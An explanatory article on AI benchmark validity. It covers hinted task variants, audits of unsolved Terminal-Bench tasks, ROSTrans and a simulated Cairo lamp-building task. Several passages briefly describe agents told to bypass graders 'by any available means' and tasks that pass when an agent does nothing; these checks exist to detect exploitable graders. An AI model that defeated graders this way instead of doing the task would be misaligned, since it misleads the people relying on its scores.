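# Guided variants of benchmark tasks: telling hard tasks from broken ones

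## Why a score of zero needs explaining, and what a guided variant is

A benchmark for AI systems is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for scoring attempts at them. In older benchmarks, a model answers questions and a script compares each answer with a key. In an agentic benchmark, an agent (a language model with tools such as a command line or a web browser) works through many steps in a computer environment, and a grader (a program, a test suite or a judge) then determines whether the result counts as a solution. The solve rate, which developers quote when they release models, is the share of attempts that the grader accepts. A task that none of the evaluated systems has solved, called an all-fail task, may be too hard for current systems, or it may be broken.

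That reading is unreliable because very hard tasks and impossible tasks both score 0%. A grader that rejects every correct answer produces the same zeros as a problem too hard for every model tested. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined 125 all-fail tasks and could not vouch for 47 of them.

Unexplained zeros also distort overall scores. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of calls to software services, contains groups of tasks that no model passed on any attempt. The pooled pass rate is 77.0% with those groups and 83.7% without them, though the ranking of the models stays the same. The zeros are equally consistent with real difficulty and with instructions that omit something the grader checks, and the paper does not establish which explanation is correct.

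### The parts of a task and how they fail

An agentic task has at least five parts, and a fault in any one of them can produce a zero. Three publications provide examples. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audits the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) includes a human review of tasks from many existing benchmarks. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) gives advice on task design based on experience building Terminal-Bench.

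| Part | What it is | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The text that tells the solver what to achieve | Buchanan and colleagues found a task whose grader required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which nobody had written into the instruction |
| Files | The data and code the solver starts from | In an audio benchmark covered by *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, conversion software dropped the recordings before the agent received the task |
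| Environment | The machine, its software, its network access and its limits on time and memory | In four simulated-assistant tasks from the same review, the event that should set off the grading never fires |
| Reference solution | The author's own answer, which the solver does not see | Bercovich warns of solutions that rely on private knowledge, such as the key in an encryption task |
| Grader | The program, test suite or judge that accepts or rejects the result | One grader in the Harbor review accepts "0.304" and rejects "30.4 percentage points", with no such rule in the instruction |

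Careful construction reduces these faults but does not eliminate them. Before its release, Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, auditing with language models and deliberate attempts at cheating, but Buchanan and colleagues still found defects in 28 tasks. Of these, 57% had a mismatch between instruction and grader, 43% relied on something external, such as a software package or a website, that had changed since release, and 29% had problems caused by limits on resources such as memory and disk space (a task can have more than one defect). Agents had often been producing valid solutions to five tasks with pass rates of at most 15%, and repairs centred on the grader raised those rates to more than 50%.

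### Solvable tasks and fair tasks

A task is solvable if some correct solution can run in the environment and pass the grader. A solvable task is fair if the solver can learn every requirement the grader enforces, either from the instruction or by investigating the environment. A debugging task can therefore omit the bug's location and still be fair, because the solver is supposed to find it. A requirement is undisclosed if the solver has no reasonable way to learn it, and one undisclosed requirement is enough to make a solvable task unfair.

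*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example of a task that was solvable but unfair. The benchmark asks agents to change real software projects and grades the changes with hidden tests. One task, in a project called vuls, asked for a scan of the applications installed on a Mac. When the scanner could not read an application's name, it had to use the name of the folder instead. For a folder called Sample.app, the hidden test expected "Sample". The reference solution removes the ".app" ending, but the instruction didn't mention this, and agents that reported "Sample.app" failed. No configuration tested on the original version solved the task, although the reference solution passes the test. After engineers added the missing rule to the instruction, all five systems solved it.

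This was not a freak. In a group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every earlier configuration had failed 18.

Both kinds of fault violate task validity, a standard defined in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of checks for people who build or use agentic benchmarks. The paper defines a task as valid when it is solvable if and only if the agent has the target capability, the ability the task is supposed to measure. "Solvable" here depends on the agent, whereas in the definition above it is a property of the task alone.

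The "only if" half rules out shortcuts. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 38% of the airline tasks are intentionally impossible, and an agent passes them by leaving the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes them.

The "if" half rules out tasks that an agent fails despite having the ability. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, violated this half when websites changed after its release. Of its 46 tasks in the Chrome browser, 13 stopped working, and one leading agent's score in that section came out 28 percentage points too low. An all-fail task puts the "if" half in doubt. An undisclosed requirement also violates it, because an agent can't use programming skill to work out which of two reasonable names a hidden test requires. Zhu and colleagues found flaws in task validity in seven of the ten widely used benchmarks they assessed.

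### The guided variant

A guided variant keeps a benchmark task, its environment and its grader the same but gives the solver extra information. A paired experiment compares the solve rate of guided runs with that of unguided runs, where the solver attempts the task as the benchmark normally presents it.

For the comparison to be meaningful, only the information can change. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues proposed a strict version, which they call a controlled hint ladder, but did not run it. The experiment would keep the task version, environment, grader, model, budget, tools, retry rules and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) the same. The experimenters would write the hints in advance and repeat the trials at each step.

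Buchanan and colleagues found that a longer time limit alone closed a gap of 20 percentage points between two harnesses running the same model, GPT 5.4. An experimenter who gave an agent both a hint and extra time could easily credit the hint for an improvement that came from the extra time. The number of attempts also matters, because an agent that occasionally solves a task can still fail every time in a handful of attempts.

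Bercovich recommends a looser form of the same check to test the grader. The designer temporarily over-specifies the instruction, by naming the method or adding hints, to see whether a well-guided agent can produce an answer that the grader accepts. If it can, the difficulty lay in choosing the approach. If it still fails, the designer should look harder at the grader. Bercovich notes that success shows only that the grader accepts the method named in the hint, and that it might still reject a different correct method.

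Help comes in several strengths. Suppose that a task asks the solver to speed up a slow database query. From weakest to strongest, a designer could offer:

1. a pointer to the relevant part: the delay comes from the second half of the query;
2. background knowledge: an explanation of how the database chooses between searching an index and reading a whole table;
3. a plan: measure the delay, rewrite the second half as a join, check that the results match, measure again;
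4. pseudocode: the structure of the rewritten query in outline, without working syntax;
5. partial working code: the first half of the new query, ready to run.

The hint level is how much of the solution, or of the knowledge needed for it, the variant reveals. The order above is rough, because a solver that lacks only one fact may gain more from background knowledge than from a detailed plan that relies on that fact without stating it.

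Published work contains several of these forms. Dan and colleagues found accidental pointers in tasks. One instruction named the block of error-handling code that the agent should change, so they treated it as a leak and rewrote the instruction to describe only the required behaviour. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) supplies plans as workflows written for each task, and requires a good workflow to respect the task's public constraints. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) takes a correct solution and either cuts it short or masks parts of it, so the experimenter can set the hint level as a number. It first rewrites the solution to remove the final answer, because a model could otherwise copy it without doing the remaining work.

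Strong hints can also hide a fault. In the Terminal-Bench task with the undisclosed rule about the database file, a solver that added an index to the database would change the file and fail. A solver given partial code for a rewritten query that left the file alone might pass this unfair task without learning that the rule existed. Success under guidance is therefore evidence that a task is solvable, but whether the task is fair depends on what the hint contained that an unguided solver could not have found out.

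### Other checks on solvability

Benchmark designers have other ways to check whether a task can be done. The most common is the reference run, in which they run the task author's own solution through the environment and the grader. A pass shows that the grader accepts one solution, but it doesn't show that the task is fair, because the author already knew everything the grader would look for. The vuls task would have passed a reference run.

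A human solver who works from the instruction alone can show that the instruction is sufficient, which the reference run can't. Dan and colleagues checked their repairs this way. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, implemented the edited instruction, and they kept the repair only if the result passed the hidden tests. Checking that a task can be solved is different from measuring how well people do on it. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, confirms that a workable path exists under each of its test conditions but reports no human baseline.

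In expert review, a specialist reads the task and looks for faults. Bercovich wants reviewers who could solve the task themselves, because others tend to correct details and leave a bad idea in place. Good review is expensive. Dan and colleagues hired 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours judging suspected defects.

The most direct proof that a task can be solved is for any model to solve it without cheating. *SearchArt* (2026), which builds search tasks for training agents, treats one matching answer among several attempts as evidence of a valid path to the answer. If no attempt succeeds, the question may be too difficult or invalid, so it goes through further checks. *X-Coder* (2026) takes the failures of a strong model, GPT-5-High, as a practical sign that a programming task may be flawed. That is reasonable for filtering a large pool of machine-written exercises, but it would be a poor rule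 for a benchmark meant to exceed current models, because it would cast suspicion on the very tasks the benchmark needs. *HERA* (2026), which pairs feasible tasks with infeasible versions of them, follows the stricter rule that a model's failure alone does not show a task to be infeasible.

An all-fail task is one that no model has solved, and the guided variant is the closest substitute for a solve. A reference run replays an answer prepared in advance, whereas a guided agent must usually still build much of a solution inside the environment. Its solution will often differ from the author's, so it tests the grader somewhat more broadly.

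### An early hint test

Researchers were giving models hints to find out why they failed before the current agentic benchmarks existed. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could find a general rule from a few examples. In one of its datasets, BIG-Bench-F, the model sees several lists of numbers before and after a transformation, and must work out the transformation and apply it to a new list. Scores were low, and the researchers wanted to know whether the models had failed to understand the task.

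They therefore added hints to the prompt, each a solved example from the training data with its lists, its answer and the Python function that produced the answer. The accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 0.301 without hints to 0.355 with one hint, and more hints did not raise it further. GPT-4 showed no significant change. Gendron and colleagues concluded that the tasks were difficult and that the models' misunderstanding of them did not explain their poor performance.

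The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The dataset has 250 test items, so if the hint test used all of them, the rise for GPT-3.5-Turbo amounts to about 13 items, which chance could produce. The hints were also solutions to other problems, so they showed the model what sort of answer to give but nothing about the particular rule it had to find. *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* (Yun, 2025) later replicated the poor results of this line of work, but its additional experiments are a reason to interpret those results with more nuance before drawing strong conclusions.

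Gendron and colleagues argued from a hint that failed. A hint can fail because the tasks are hard, but also because it left out what the solver needed or because the answer key is wrong, so even repeated failures don't show whether a task is hard or broken. A solvability check relies on a hint that worked. If a guided solver completes the task honestly even once and the grader accepts the result, the environment must allow a solution and the grader must be able to accept one.

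## An audit of 125 unsolved Terminal-Bench tasks

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues had no guided runs for their 125 all-fail tasks, so they had to use other evidence to judge which zero scores were reliable. Their audit therefore shows how much the usual checks can establish without hints.

The tasks come from the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, also known as Frontier-Bench, the name used at its launch in July 2026 (Bharadwaj, Romero Calvo and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier-Bench*). The record, which includes proposals that reviewers rejected, holds 1,081 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared project), 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trials, with $105,933 of logged spending on agents. The first release had only 74 tasks, according to Terminal-Bench, so at least 51 of the 125 all-fail tasks were not in it. The audit is partly an inside view, because Bercovich co-wrote it and is a senior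 reviewer of the benchmark.

### Three controls

Of the trials, 21,219 were ordinary attempts by agents. The rest were controls, which test the task instead of the agent.

The record contains 1,605 reference runs. A passing run shows that the task can be solved in at least one way. If a reference run fails, a score of zero on that task can't be interpreted until someone repairs the solution, the grader or the files.

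In another 1,309 trials, the grader received an empty submission, which it should reject. This control rules out only the simplest leak, like the one in τ-bench, where an agent that does nothing passes some of the tasks.

In the remaining 4,668 trials, the agent was told to pass by any available means. A success shows that an agent can bypass the grader, while a failure shows only that this agent did not find a way around it on this attempt. The control matters even for a task with no legitimate solution on record, because the first apparent solution might bypass the grader.

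Empty submissions and bypass trials both detect graders that accept invalid solutions. When a task is unsolved, the bigger concern is that the grader rejects correct solutions, and only the reference run checks for that.

### Five outcomes behind one score

The researchers counted a pass as honest only if it came from an ordinary trial. For each task without an honest pass, they went through these rules in order and stopped at the first that applied:

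1. If the reference solution fails, the task has a broken reference and needs repair. This applied to 14 tasks.
2. If infrastructure failures, such as an environment the agent cannot reach, make up at least half of the ordinary failures, the task is infrastructure-limited. This applied to 8.
3. If there is strict evidence that an agent can bypass the grader, the task is passable only by exploit, and the maintainers should redesign or exclude it. This applied to 4.
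4. If the record has at least one reference run and every recorded one passed, the task is a "certified-unsolved candidate" and can stay in the benchmark. This applied to 78.
5. Any other task has uncertified solvability. This applied to 21.

The third rule required that the agent leave behind something that defeated the check at the moment of grading, and that the researchers find it without relying on the score. Gaining access to the grader's files was not enough, and a change that the agent later reversed did not count.

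Certification is therefore a modest claim. It means that the author's solution worked, that infrastructure did not cause most of the failures, and that nobody found a bypass. The number of tasks that qualify depends on how much evidence one demands:

| Requirement, added to those above it | Tasks remaining |
|---|---|
| No honest pass | 125 |
| At least one passing reference run | 85 |
| Infrastructure failures below half of ordinary failures | 79 |
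| No strict evidence of a bypass | 78 |
| At least two reference runs | 25 |

Forty tasks drop out at the second row because they have no passing reference run. All 21 uncertified tasks must be among them, because a passing run would have put them in the fourth row, and that row contains only the 78 certified tasks. For these 21, the easiest next step is to run the reference solution.

The last row excludes 53 tasks that have only one reference run each. The researchers used an archive left over from building the benchmark. It averages about two and a half reference runs per scored task, but many tasks have only one.

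A single pass can't reveal a grader that accepts the same solution on some days and rejects it on others. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich says that hundreds of repeated grader runs should produce no failures. Repeated runs also catch tasks that break after release. When Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, their cheaper AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks had broken because outside software or websites had changed. The researchers relied instead on rerunning the reference solutions, because every defect of this kind made the reference solution fail.

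### Two zeros compared

The task iron-codex has no honest pass in 33 trials. Its reference solution passes, and infrastructure failures do not dominate. The median failed attempt used 275,373 output tokens (the units of text that a model writes), so the agents did a lot of work before failing. Another task, pipeline-tied-weights, also scores 0%, but infrastructure failures ended all 18 ordinary attempts before any substantive work began, so only the iron-codex result could be evidence about what agents can do.

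Even for iron-codex, the token count measures how much work agents did but not what they worked on. Agents can spend most of an attempt installing software and never reach the intended problem. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues treat whether agents reached it as a separate question, which they leave open where the logs are inconclusive. Bercovich recommends comparing where agents fail with where the author expected the difficulty to be. If every attempt fails somewhere else, the task is hard for the wrong reason.

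Token counts are more informative for tasks that some agent has solved. For each of 346 such tasks, the researchers found the fewest output tokens used in any recorded honest pass. The median of these minimums was 24,829 for the 217 tasks that agents rarely solved and 12,388 for the 129 more tractable ones. When one task was drawn at random from each group, the task from the harder group had a 75% chance of having the higher minimum. An all-fail task has no successful attempt to measure, so this method can't show whether it is hard.

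### How well the labels hold up

An automatic panel of judges reviewed 53 contested trials. It was unanimous on 48, and its majority verdict matched the human labels on 41. If both figures refer to the same trials, at least seven unanimous verdicts contradicted the human labels, so the panel's consistency is weak evidence of its accuracy.

The other checks were more reassuring. The researchers tried to overturn 12 selected labels, and all of them held. Moving the threshold for infrastructure failures to nearby values changed the labels of only one to three tasks. The broad division of the 125 tasks is therefore fairly stable, although domain experts did not re-examine every task. The thin reference evidence is a bigger concern, because requiring a second run removes two-thirds of the certified group.

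### How false difficulty gets in

The record also contains 555 pull requests that the maintainers closed without accepting. A language model read the review discussions once and assigned each proposal a main reason for rejection. The labels are therefore approximate, and a proposal with several faults still has only one. The most common reason was that the task was too easy. The average solve rates differ by reason:

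| Main reason for rejection | Mean solve rate |
|---|---|
| Not difficult enough | 64% |
| Poor quality or metadata | 45% |
| Grader open to bypass | 41% |
| Broken or inconsistent setup | 18% |
| Ambiguous or underspecified instruction | 17% |
| Grader too closely fitted to one solution, or task too hard | 10% |

Selecting tasks by low solve rate alone would pick up ambiguous and broken tasks along with the hard ones. Agents had attempted 349 of the rejected tasks, and about 42% of these had a solve rate of 20% or less.

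Some authors create the problem while trying to make a task harder. Bercovich describes authors who remove words from a working instruction until the agents fail. Others build a task with an AI system and then remove parts of the solution, with no evidence that a solver could reconstruct them from what is left. A reference run can miss both practices. For example, the author's script still passes after a sentence is deleted from the instruction.

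### Knowledge hidden in the reference solution

The main weakness of a reference run is that the author can put the answer straight into the solution, even if the instruction and the environment never reveal it.

Bercovich (2026) had already warned about this in the guideline *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, using the example of a task about processing invoices that contain typing errors. The task writer's solution matches misspelt words by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes that separate two words. This looks like a general method, but it fits the data because the same person invented the typing errors, and could just as easily have invented some that it would miss.

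*Good Benchmarks* turns the warning into a rule that a reference solution must investigate before it answers. In a debugging task, the script should run commands that reveal what is wrong before applying the repair. It must also work from the same information the agent has. A script that goes straight to the repair may depend on something only the author knew. Bercovich treats a hardcoded solution as a reason to examine the task more closely, not to reject it automatically.

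The rule makes hidden knowledge easier to spot, but an author could still get around it by adding diagnostic commands whose output the script never uses. The audit doesn't require solutions to follow this rule, so a hardcoded solution that passes still certifies its task.

Some benchmarks do meet the standard. *Visual Cipher Bench* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has 40 visual puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule from one to three drawings. Its reference solver passes all 40 using only the drawings. Two human experts also checked that the drawings contain enough evidence and that each answer is unique.

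Later repairs to Terminal-Bench show that defects can survive careful review. Its third version went through reference runs, trials by leading agents, cheating trials and expert review, yet the next version still fixed 19 tasks for inconsistent behaviour or faulty specifications. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that after the earlier repair of 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents solved several tasks they had never solved before, and no task remained unsolved.

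### ROSTrans and its 85 unsolved tasks

*ROSTrans* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can convert programs from version 1 to version 2 of the Robot Operating System (ROS), a software framework for robots. Six models made five attempts at each of 108 tasks, and 85 remained unsolved.

The researchers recognised that so many failures might mean the test setup was broken, so they defended the benchmark with two controls. They submitted every reference solution as if a model had written it, and all 108 passed. They also submitted non-working content in place of the files a model must supply, and 103 of the 108 tasks failed, as they should. They concluded that the zero scores were due to the models' solutions and not to the evaluation.

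The evidence does not support so firm a conclusion. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, helped write each reference solution and the first version of its tests. The researchers sent errors back to it for repair and accepted a task only once the solution passed the tests, so the references were almost certain to score perfectly. The corrupted files test whether graders accept bad work, and the five exceptions suggest that a few do. Neither control shows whether the tests would accept a correct program that differs from the reference.

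A model supplies only certain files. The build configuration, which declares the packages the program needs, comes from the reference solution, and the model could not edit it. In 483 attempts the program built but stopped because a module was missing, typically because the model had used a package that the configuration did not declare. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the packages named in these failures were left over from the old version of ROS, which suggests real mistakes. But a sound program with different dependencies from the reference solution could fail in the same way.

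A small human test is more persuasive. Models had failed all 300 attempts at tasks in which one program requests a service from another. One of the researchers solved two of these tasks by hand without seeing the reference solutions, and both solutions passed on the first try. At 30 attempts per task, the category has ten tasks, so the conclusion about the other eight assumes they are like these two.

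Another experiment, which the researchers ran to study how models repair their code, is better evidence of solvability than either control. They gave models feedback from running the code and allowed up to three rounds of repair. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 12 solved tasks to 53. Since all six models together had solved only 23 without feedback, at least 30 of the 85 all-fail tasks must be solvable. Extra attempts alone can't account for the gain, because the same model had solved only 14 tasks in five independent attempts.

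This is close to a guided variant, except that the information arrives after each failure. Feedback from a failed test, like a strong hint, can reveal what the test expects, so the repaired solutions do not show that the tasks are fair.

### What a guided solver would add

The feedback runs in ROSTrans had a solver other than the task's author, which the Terminal-Bench audit lacks. For a certified task in that audit, the only solution known to pass is the author's own. A guided agent that completed the task would provide a second solution to run through the grader.

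Hong and colleagues used a reference solver and hints on the same puzzles. For each of ten puzzles, they wrote a hint that stated the core rule without giving the answer or any intermediate result. Three models tried each puzzle three times, and the hints raised the solve rate from 12.2% to 51.1%. With a second type of hint, which described only how to represent the puzzle, the rate was 16.7%, so the extra text was not the main cause of the gain.

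The largest change came in three puzzles that require discovering a rule from examples. The models succeeded in none of 27 attempts without a hint and in 23 of 27 when given the rule. Each puzzle had nine attempts with the rule, so the models solved each one at least five times. This shows that all three puzzles can be solved and that the difficulty is in finding the rule.

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues suggest that if a small hint reliably turns failure into success, the original failure may have come from missing context, whereas a task that can be solved only with substantial guidance is more likely to be hard. Bercovich goes further and says that a task is weak if supplying one disputed fact changes it from very hard to very easy. That is right when the solver could not have found the fact. It does not apply to the rules of the visual puzzles, because the drawings contain the evidence for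 the rules and the puzzles measure the ability to find them.

Hints would not help with every task in the audit. In pipeline-tied-weights, for example, a plan is useless if the environment fails before the agent can begin. The best candidates are the 78 certified tasks, especially the 53 with a single reference run. Recorded spending averages about $4 per agent attempt, so five guided attempts at each of the 78 would cost roughly $1,600 at that rate, and probably more because hard tasks use more tokens. Writing and checking the hints would probably be more work than running the attempts. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues say their proposed hint experiment still needs review by domain experts, computing resources and the task owners' approval.

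## Memphis: a one-page hint that shows a simulated task can be done

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues had to judge their unsolved tasks without guided runs. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) ran their task with and without a page of advice, partly to show that it can be done. The agent manages two simulated workers in Cairo over chat. It has 7,000 Egyptian pounds and tries to deliver as many USB desk lamps as it can. The score is the number of lamps delivered, so Ahmed and Khalil compare average counts instead of solve rates.

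### From a real attempt to a simulated one

In October 2026, the researchers gave this job to GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, with two real workers and five shifts of three to four hours. The workers could shop, travel and assemble, but only a technician could do wiring. By the third shift, Sol had a working lamp. A technician had wired a small 12-volt light to a cable that raises a USB port's 5 volts, and a worker had mounted it on a folding phone stand that cost 180 pounds. The shop had five of these stands, but Sol had bought only one and never obtained another. It finished with two lamps, the second on a stand made of card.

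Memphis simulates the first two shifts. Another instance of Sol, called the world model, plays the workers, the shops, the technicians and the traffic. It works from a file that records what the real workers saw, including the five folding stands. For things they did not see, such as the stock of other shops, a program draws values from plausible ranges. Each set of draws has a number, called a seed, and the researchers used five seeds to produce five slightly different versions of the city.

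They also told the world model to include setbacks at the rates they had counted in the real attempt. A separate program decides at random when a worker makes a mistake, because the world model produced only trivial mistakes on its own.

A third instance of Sol grades the result. To count, a lamp must be a single stable object that is safe to handle, reach the client by 17:00 on the second day, and light an A4-sized area well enough to read and write. An agent that overspends scores zero.

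### Why a simulated world puts solvability in doubt

The software environment of a coding task usually responds to the same command in the same way, but a language model simulating an environment fills in missing details differently each time. In an early trial of Memphis, the simulated workers failed to deliver 14 finished lamps because, in the world model's simulation, they could not locate the client's street offline. In another trial, they reached the street easily.

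Improvisation can also make a task too easy. In an early version, an agent without the hint reached the target of five lamps by taping light strips inside card tubes. The design worked every time in the simulation, although the agent had never tested it.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured errors of this kind in seven models. Each model received the full state of a simulated system and the code of one tool, and had to predict the tool's reply and the new state. The models almost always predicted the state correctly when the tool changed nothing, but did so in only 10% to 23% of cases when it changed something. When they got the state wrong, they often still got the reply right, so an agent would have had no sign of the error.

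Those rates do not apply to Memphis. The seven models ran without extended reasoning, and the scoring required an exact match, even for values a model could not predict, such as timestamps. But the same type of error occurred in Memphis. After their final round, Ahmed and Khalil found that the world model sometimes treated details it had made up earlier as facts.

Simulated users are another source of error. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were too cooperative, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that, in the retail part of the same benchmark, tests with simulated users underestimated agents on challenging tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult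 ones. A designer therefore can't assume that a simulator will overestimate agents.

An ordinary reference run is not available either. The reference solution to Memphis is a prose plan that a script can't replay, because the simulated workers and shopkeepers respond differently each time. Instead, the hinted agent carries out the plan by talking with them.

### The plan and the hint

The plan delivers nine lamps. On the first day, one worker buys the electrical parts for all of them, with about one in five spare, and leaves them with the technician next to the LED shop. Leaving them early matters because the technician can wire only a limited number of lights a day. The other worker buys every tall phone stand within reach and metal tablet arms that clamp to a desk. On the second day, both look for more stands, collect the wired lights and assemble the lamps on the landing outside the client's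 door.

The hint is a page of notes "left by a previous project manager", which the researchers append to the task. It contains much of the knowledge behind the plan without setting out the plan itself:

- the part of the city where shops sell the lights, connectors and cables, and how a 12-volt light can run from a USB port;
- the advice that shop staff usually know an electrician, but will only say so in person;
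- a warning that phone stands can carry a light but that each shop has only a few;
- a list of earlier managers' mistakes, such as refusing stands at 150 to 220 pounds as too expensive, using the first shift only to look around, and ordering the wiring too late.

The hint leaves out how many lamps are possible, which districts have more stands, and how to fix a light to a stand. In the terms used earlier, it is mostly background knowledge with parts of a plan.

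The hint includes one detail about the grader, that supports improvised from bottles, rulers or folded paper "did not pass inspection". The task asks for a light in a useful position over a desk, which is looser than the A4 rule. A hinted agent therefore knows slightly more about the grading than an unhinted one, so its success can't settle whether the task is fair. The unhinted runs are somewhat reassuring. In one, the agent bought five low phone cradles after calling them too short, so it had understood the requirement well enough.

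Ahmed and Khalil use the hint to show that the task can be done in the simulator and, by comparing hinted with unhinted trials, to measure how much the guidance helps. One honest success with the hint is enough to show that the task can be done. Measuring how much the hint helps requires comparing averages, so the result depends on which model receives it.

### What the hint did for Sol

In the final round, Sol attempted each of the five seeds once with the hint and once without it. The researchers then ran Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, three times under each condition on the same simulator. These are the lamps delivered in each trial, with Opus's three rounds in order:

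| Seed | Sol, no hint | Sol, hint | Opus, no hint | Opus, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 7 | 0, 2, 3 | 0, 7, 7 |
| 12 | 0 | 9 | 0, 2, 8 | 8, 6, 9 |
| 13 | 1 | 13 | 8, 0, 0 | 0, 12, 12 |
| 14 | 0 | 7 | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 5, 3 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

With the hint, Sol's average rose from 1.0 lamps (95% interval 0.0 to 2.6) to 9.2 (7.4 to 11.2). Two rounds on earlier versions of the simulator gave similar results. Over all three rounds, the hint added 8.5 lamps per trial (6.9 to 10.1), and Sol did better with it on every seed in every round.

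The pooled gain is probably a little too high. In the first of the three rounds, the grader rejected eight lamps from an unhinted trial because of a threshold that the researchers later removed. If all eight had counted, the gain would be about 7.9. The correction is small compared with the effect, but here too a grader may have rejected valid work.

The solvability check matters most on seeds 11, 12 and 14, where Sol delivered no lamps without the hint. With the hint, it delivered seven, nine and seven, so neither the simulated city nor the grader made success impossible on those seeds. Each seed has to be checked separately, because success in a city with many stands doesn't show that the task can be done in a city with few.

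The evidence that nine lamps are possible is weaker. Ahmed and Khalil report that hinted trials reached ten or more on every seed, but that includes trials on the two earlier versions of the simulator. On the final version, neither agent delivered more than seven lamps on seeds 11 and 14, though nine may well be possible there.

The failures without the hint also look like failures of management. On seed 12, Sol turned down five folding stands and five clamp arms in the first 15 minutes. Later it told the workers to fix the lights to water bottles, but at a height of about 11 cm the light fell next to the page. On seeds 10 and 13, it relied on ready-made USB light strips and stopped looking when the first shops ran out. On seed 11, it found the right parts and the technician but did not order the wiring until the second afternoon. At the deadline, two finished lamps were still two minutes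 from the client's door.

### What the audits caught and what they missed

An agent's success with the hint proves little if it resulted from a simulator error. A separate instance of Opus therefore audited each trial, reading every exchange with the world model to find where the simulator or the grader had changed the number of lamps. Before the final round, the researchers set three conditions for ending development. There could be no errors that had probably changed a count, each count had to be within one lamp of the range the auditor considered fair, and the auditors' expected counts had to differ from the real ones by no more than half a lamp on average. The final round was the first to meet all three conditions.

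The auditor judged seven of Sol's ten trials fair, two mostly fair, and one only partly fair. In the partly fair trial, on seed 11 with the hint, the simulated technician refused three times to take another batch, although the facts file allowed it, and Sol gave up a planned search for stands. The auditor estimated a roughly 45% chance that the refusals reduced the number of lamps Sol delivered, and put a fair count between 7 and 11. In one of the mostly fair trials, on seed 13 without the hint, the LED shop didn't mention the technician next door, although its entry required it to. The auditor saw a 25% chance that this reduced Sol's count by one to three lamps. Even three more lamps would have left that trial far below the 13 Sol delivered with the hint.

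One of Opus's hinted trials did worse. A worker left a shop without seeing its last tall stand, and the auditor estimated about a 60% chance that the trial missed a ninth lamp because of this. The auditor still labelled the trial mostly fair, although it was not fair by the researchers' definition, so the label was less reliable than the details in the audit. A human reviewer who checked four of the audits agreed with three verdicts and accepted 13 of 19 findings without reservation.

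The audits compared each trial with the facts file, so they could not reveal an error in the file itself. In the real attempt, technicians missed three of five promised times, but in Sol's final round, the technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of their promises. This made the hint's approach easier than it should have been.

Ahmed and Khalil replayed the hinted trials with delays added. Delays of 30 to 60 minutes lost about 0.04 lamps per trial, because the lamps were usually ready days before the workers collected them. If lamps promised for the day of collection were about two hours late, the loss would be 1.2 to 2.3 lamps. Both figures understate the loss because they ignore lamps beyond the ninth, but most of the gain from the hint would probably remain.

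Other errors made the task harder for the agents. All 44 long car rides in Sol's final round ran late, compared with four of six in the real attempt, and a worker's first request for an item failed more often than it had in Cairo.

### A hint fitted to one model

Opus gained 2.4 lamps from the hint (0.3 to 4.4), less than a third of Sol's gain in the final round. Without the hint, Opus delivered more lamps than Sol, so general weakness does not explain the difference.

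The hint's history offers a better explanation. The researchers revised it twice with Sol as the agent, and the last revision added advice about mistakes Sol had made in an earlier simulator. There, 14 of Sol's 16 audited trials had failed on improvised stands, which the hint warns against at length. Opus instead stopped looking for lights or stands while more were still within reach in 11 of its 15 unhinted trials, by the researchers' classification.

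The hint did little to correct this. Opus fell short of nine lamps in 27 of its 30 trials, with and without the hint, and in 22 of those the number of stands was the limit. Opus usually searched two or three districts and never sent a worker to the other districts that sold stands. In one hinted trial, a worker offered to search a district where two shops had tall stands, and Opus declined. Stands also limited Sol, which had only seven tall stands in each of its two hinted trials that fell short of nine lamps. On seed 14, it left three metal arms unused because it had not bought the tape or clips to attach the lights.

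Research on other kinds of guidance suggests that advice can fit one model better than another. Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, turned the errors of small models into short advice. On average, advice drawn from a model's own errors raised its success rate by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for advice drawn from another model's errors. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts optimised for one model lowered the accuracy of other models by 1.4% on average.

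Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Skill Transfer* that written instructions which help a strong agent may do little for a weak one. They attribute this to steps that the instructions leave implicit and only the strong agent fills in. The Memphis hint also leaves a step implicit, although Opus is not the weaker manager there. According to the notes, nearby shops may have no stands, but the reader must infer that a worker should try another district.

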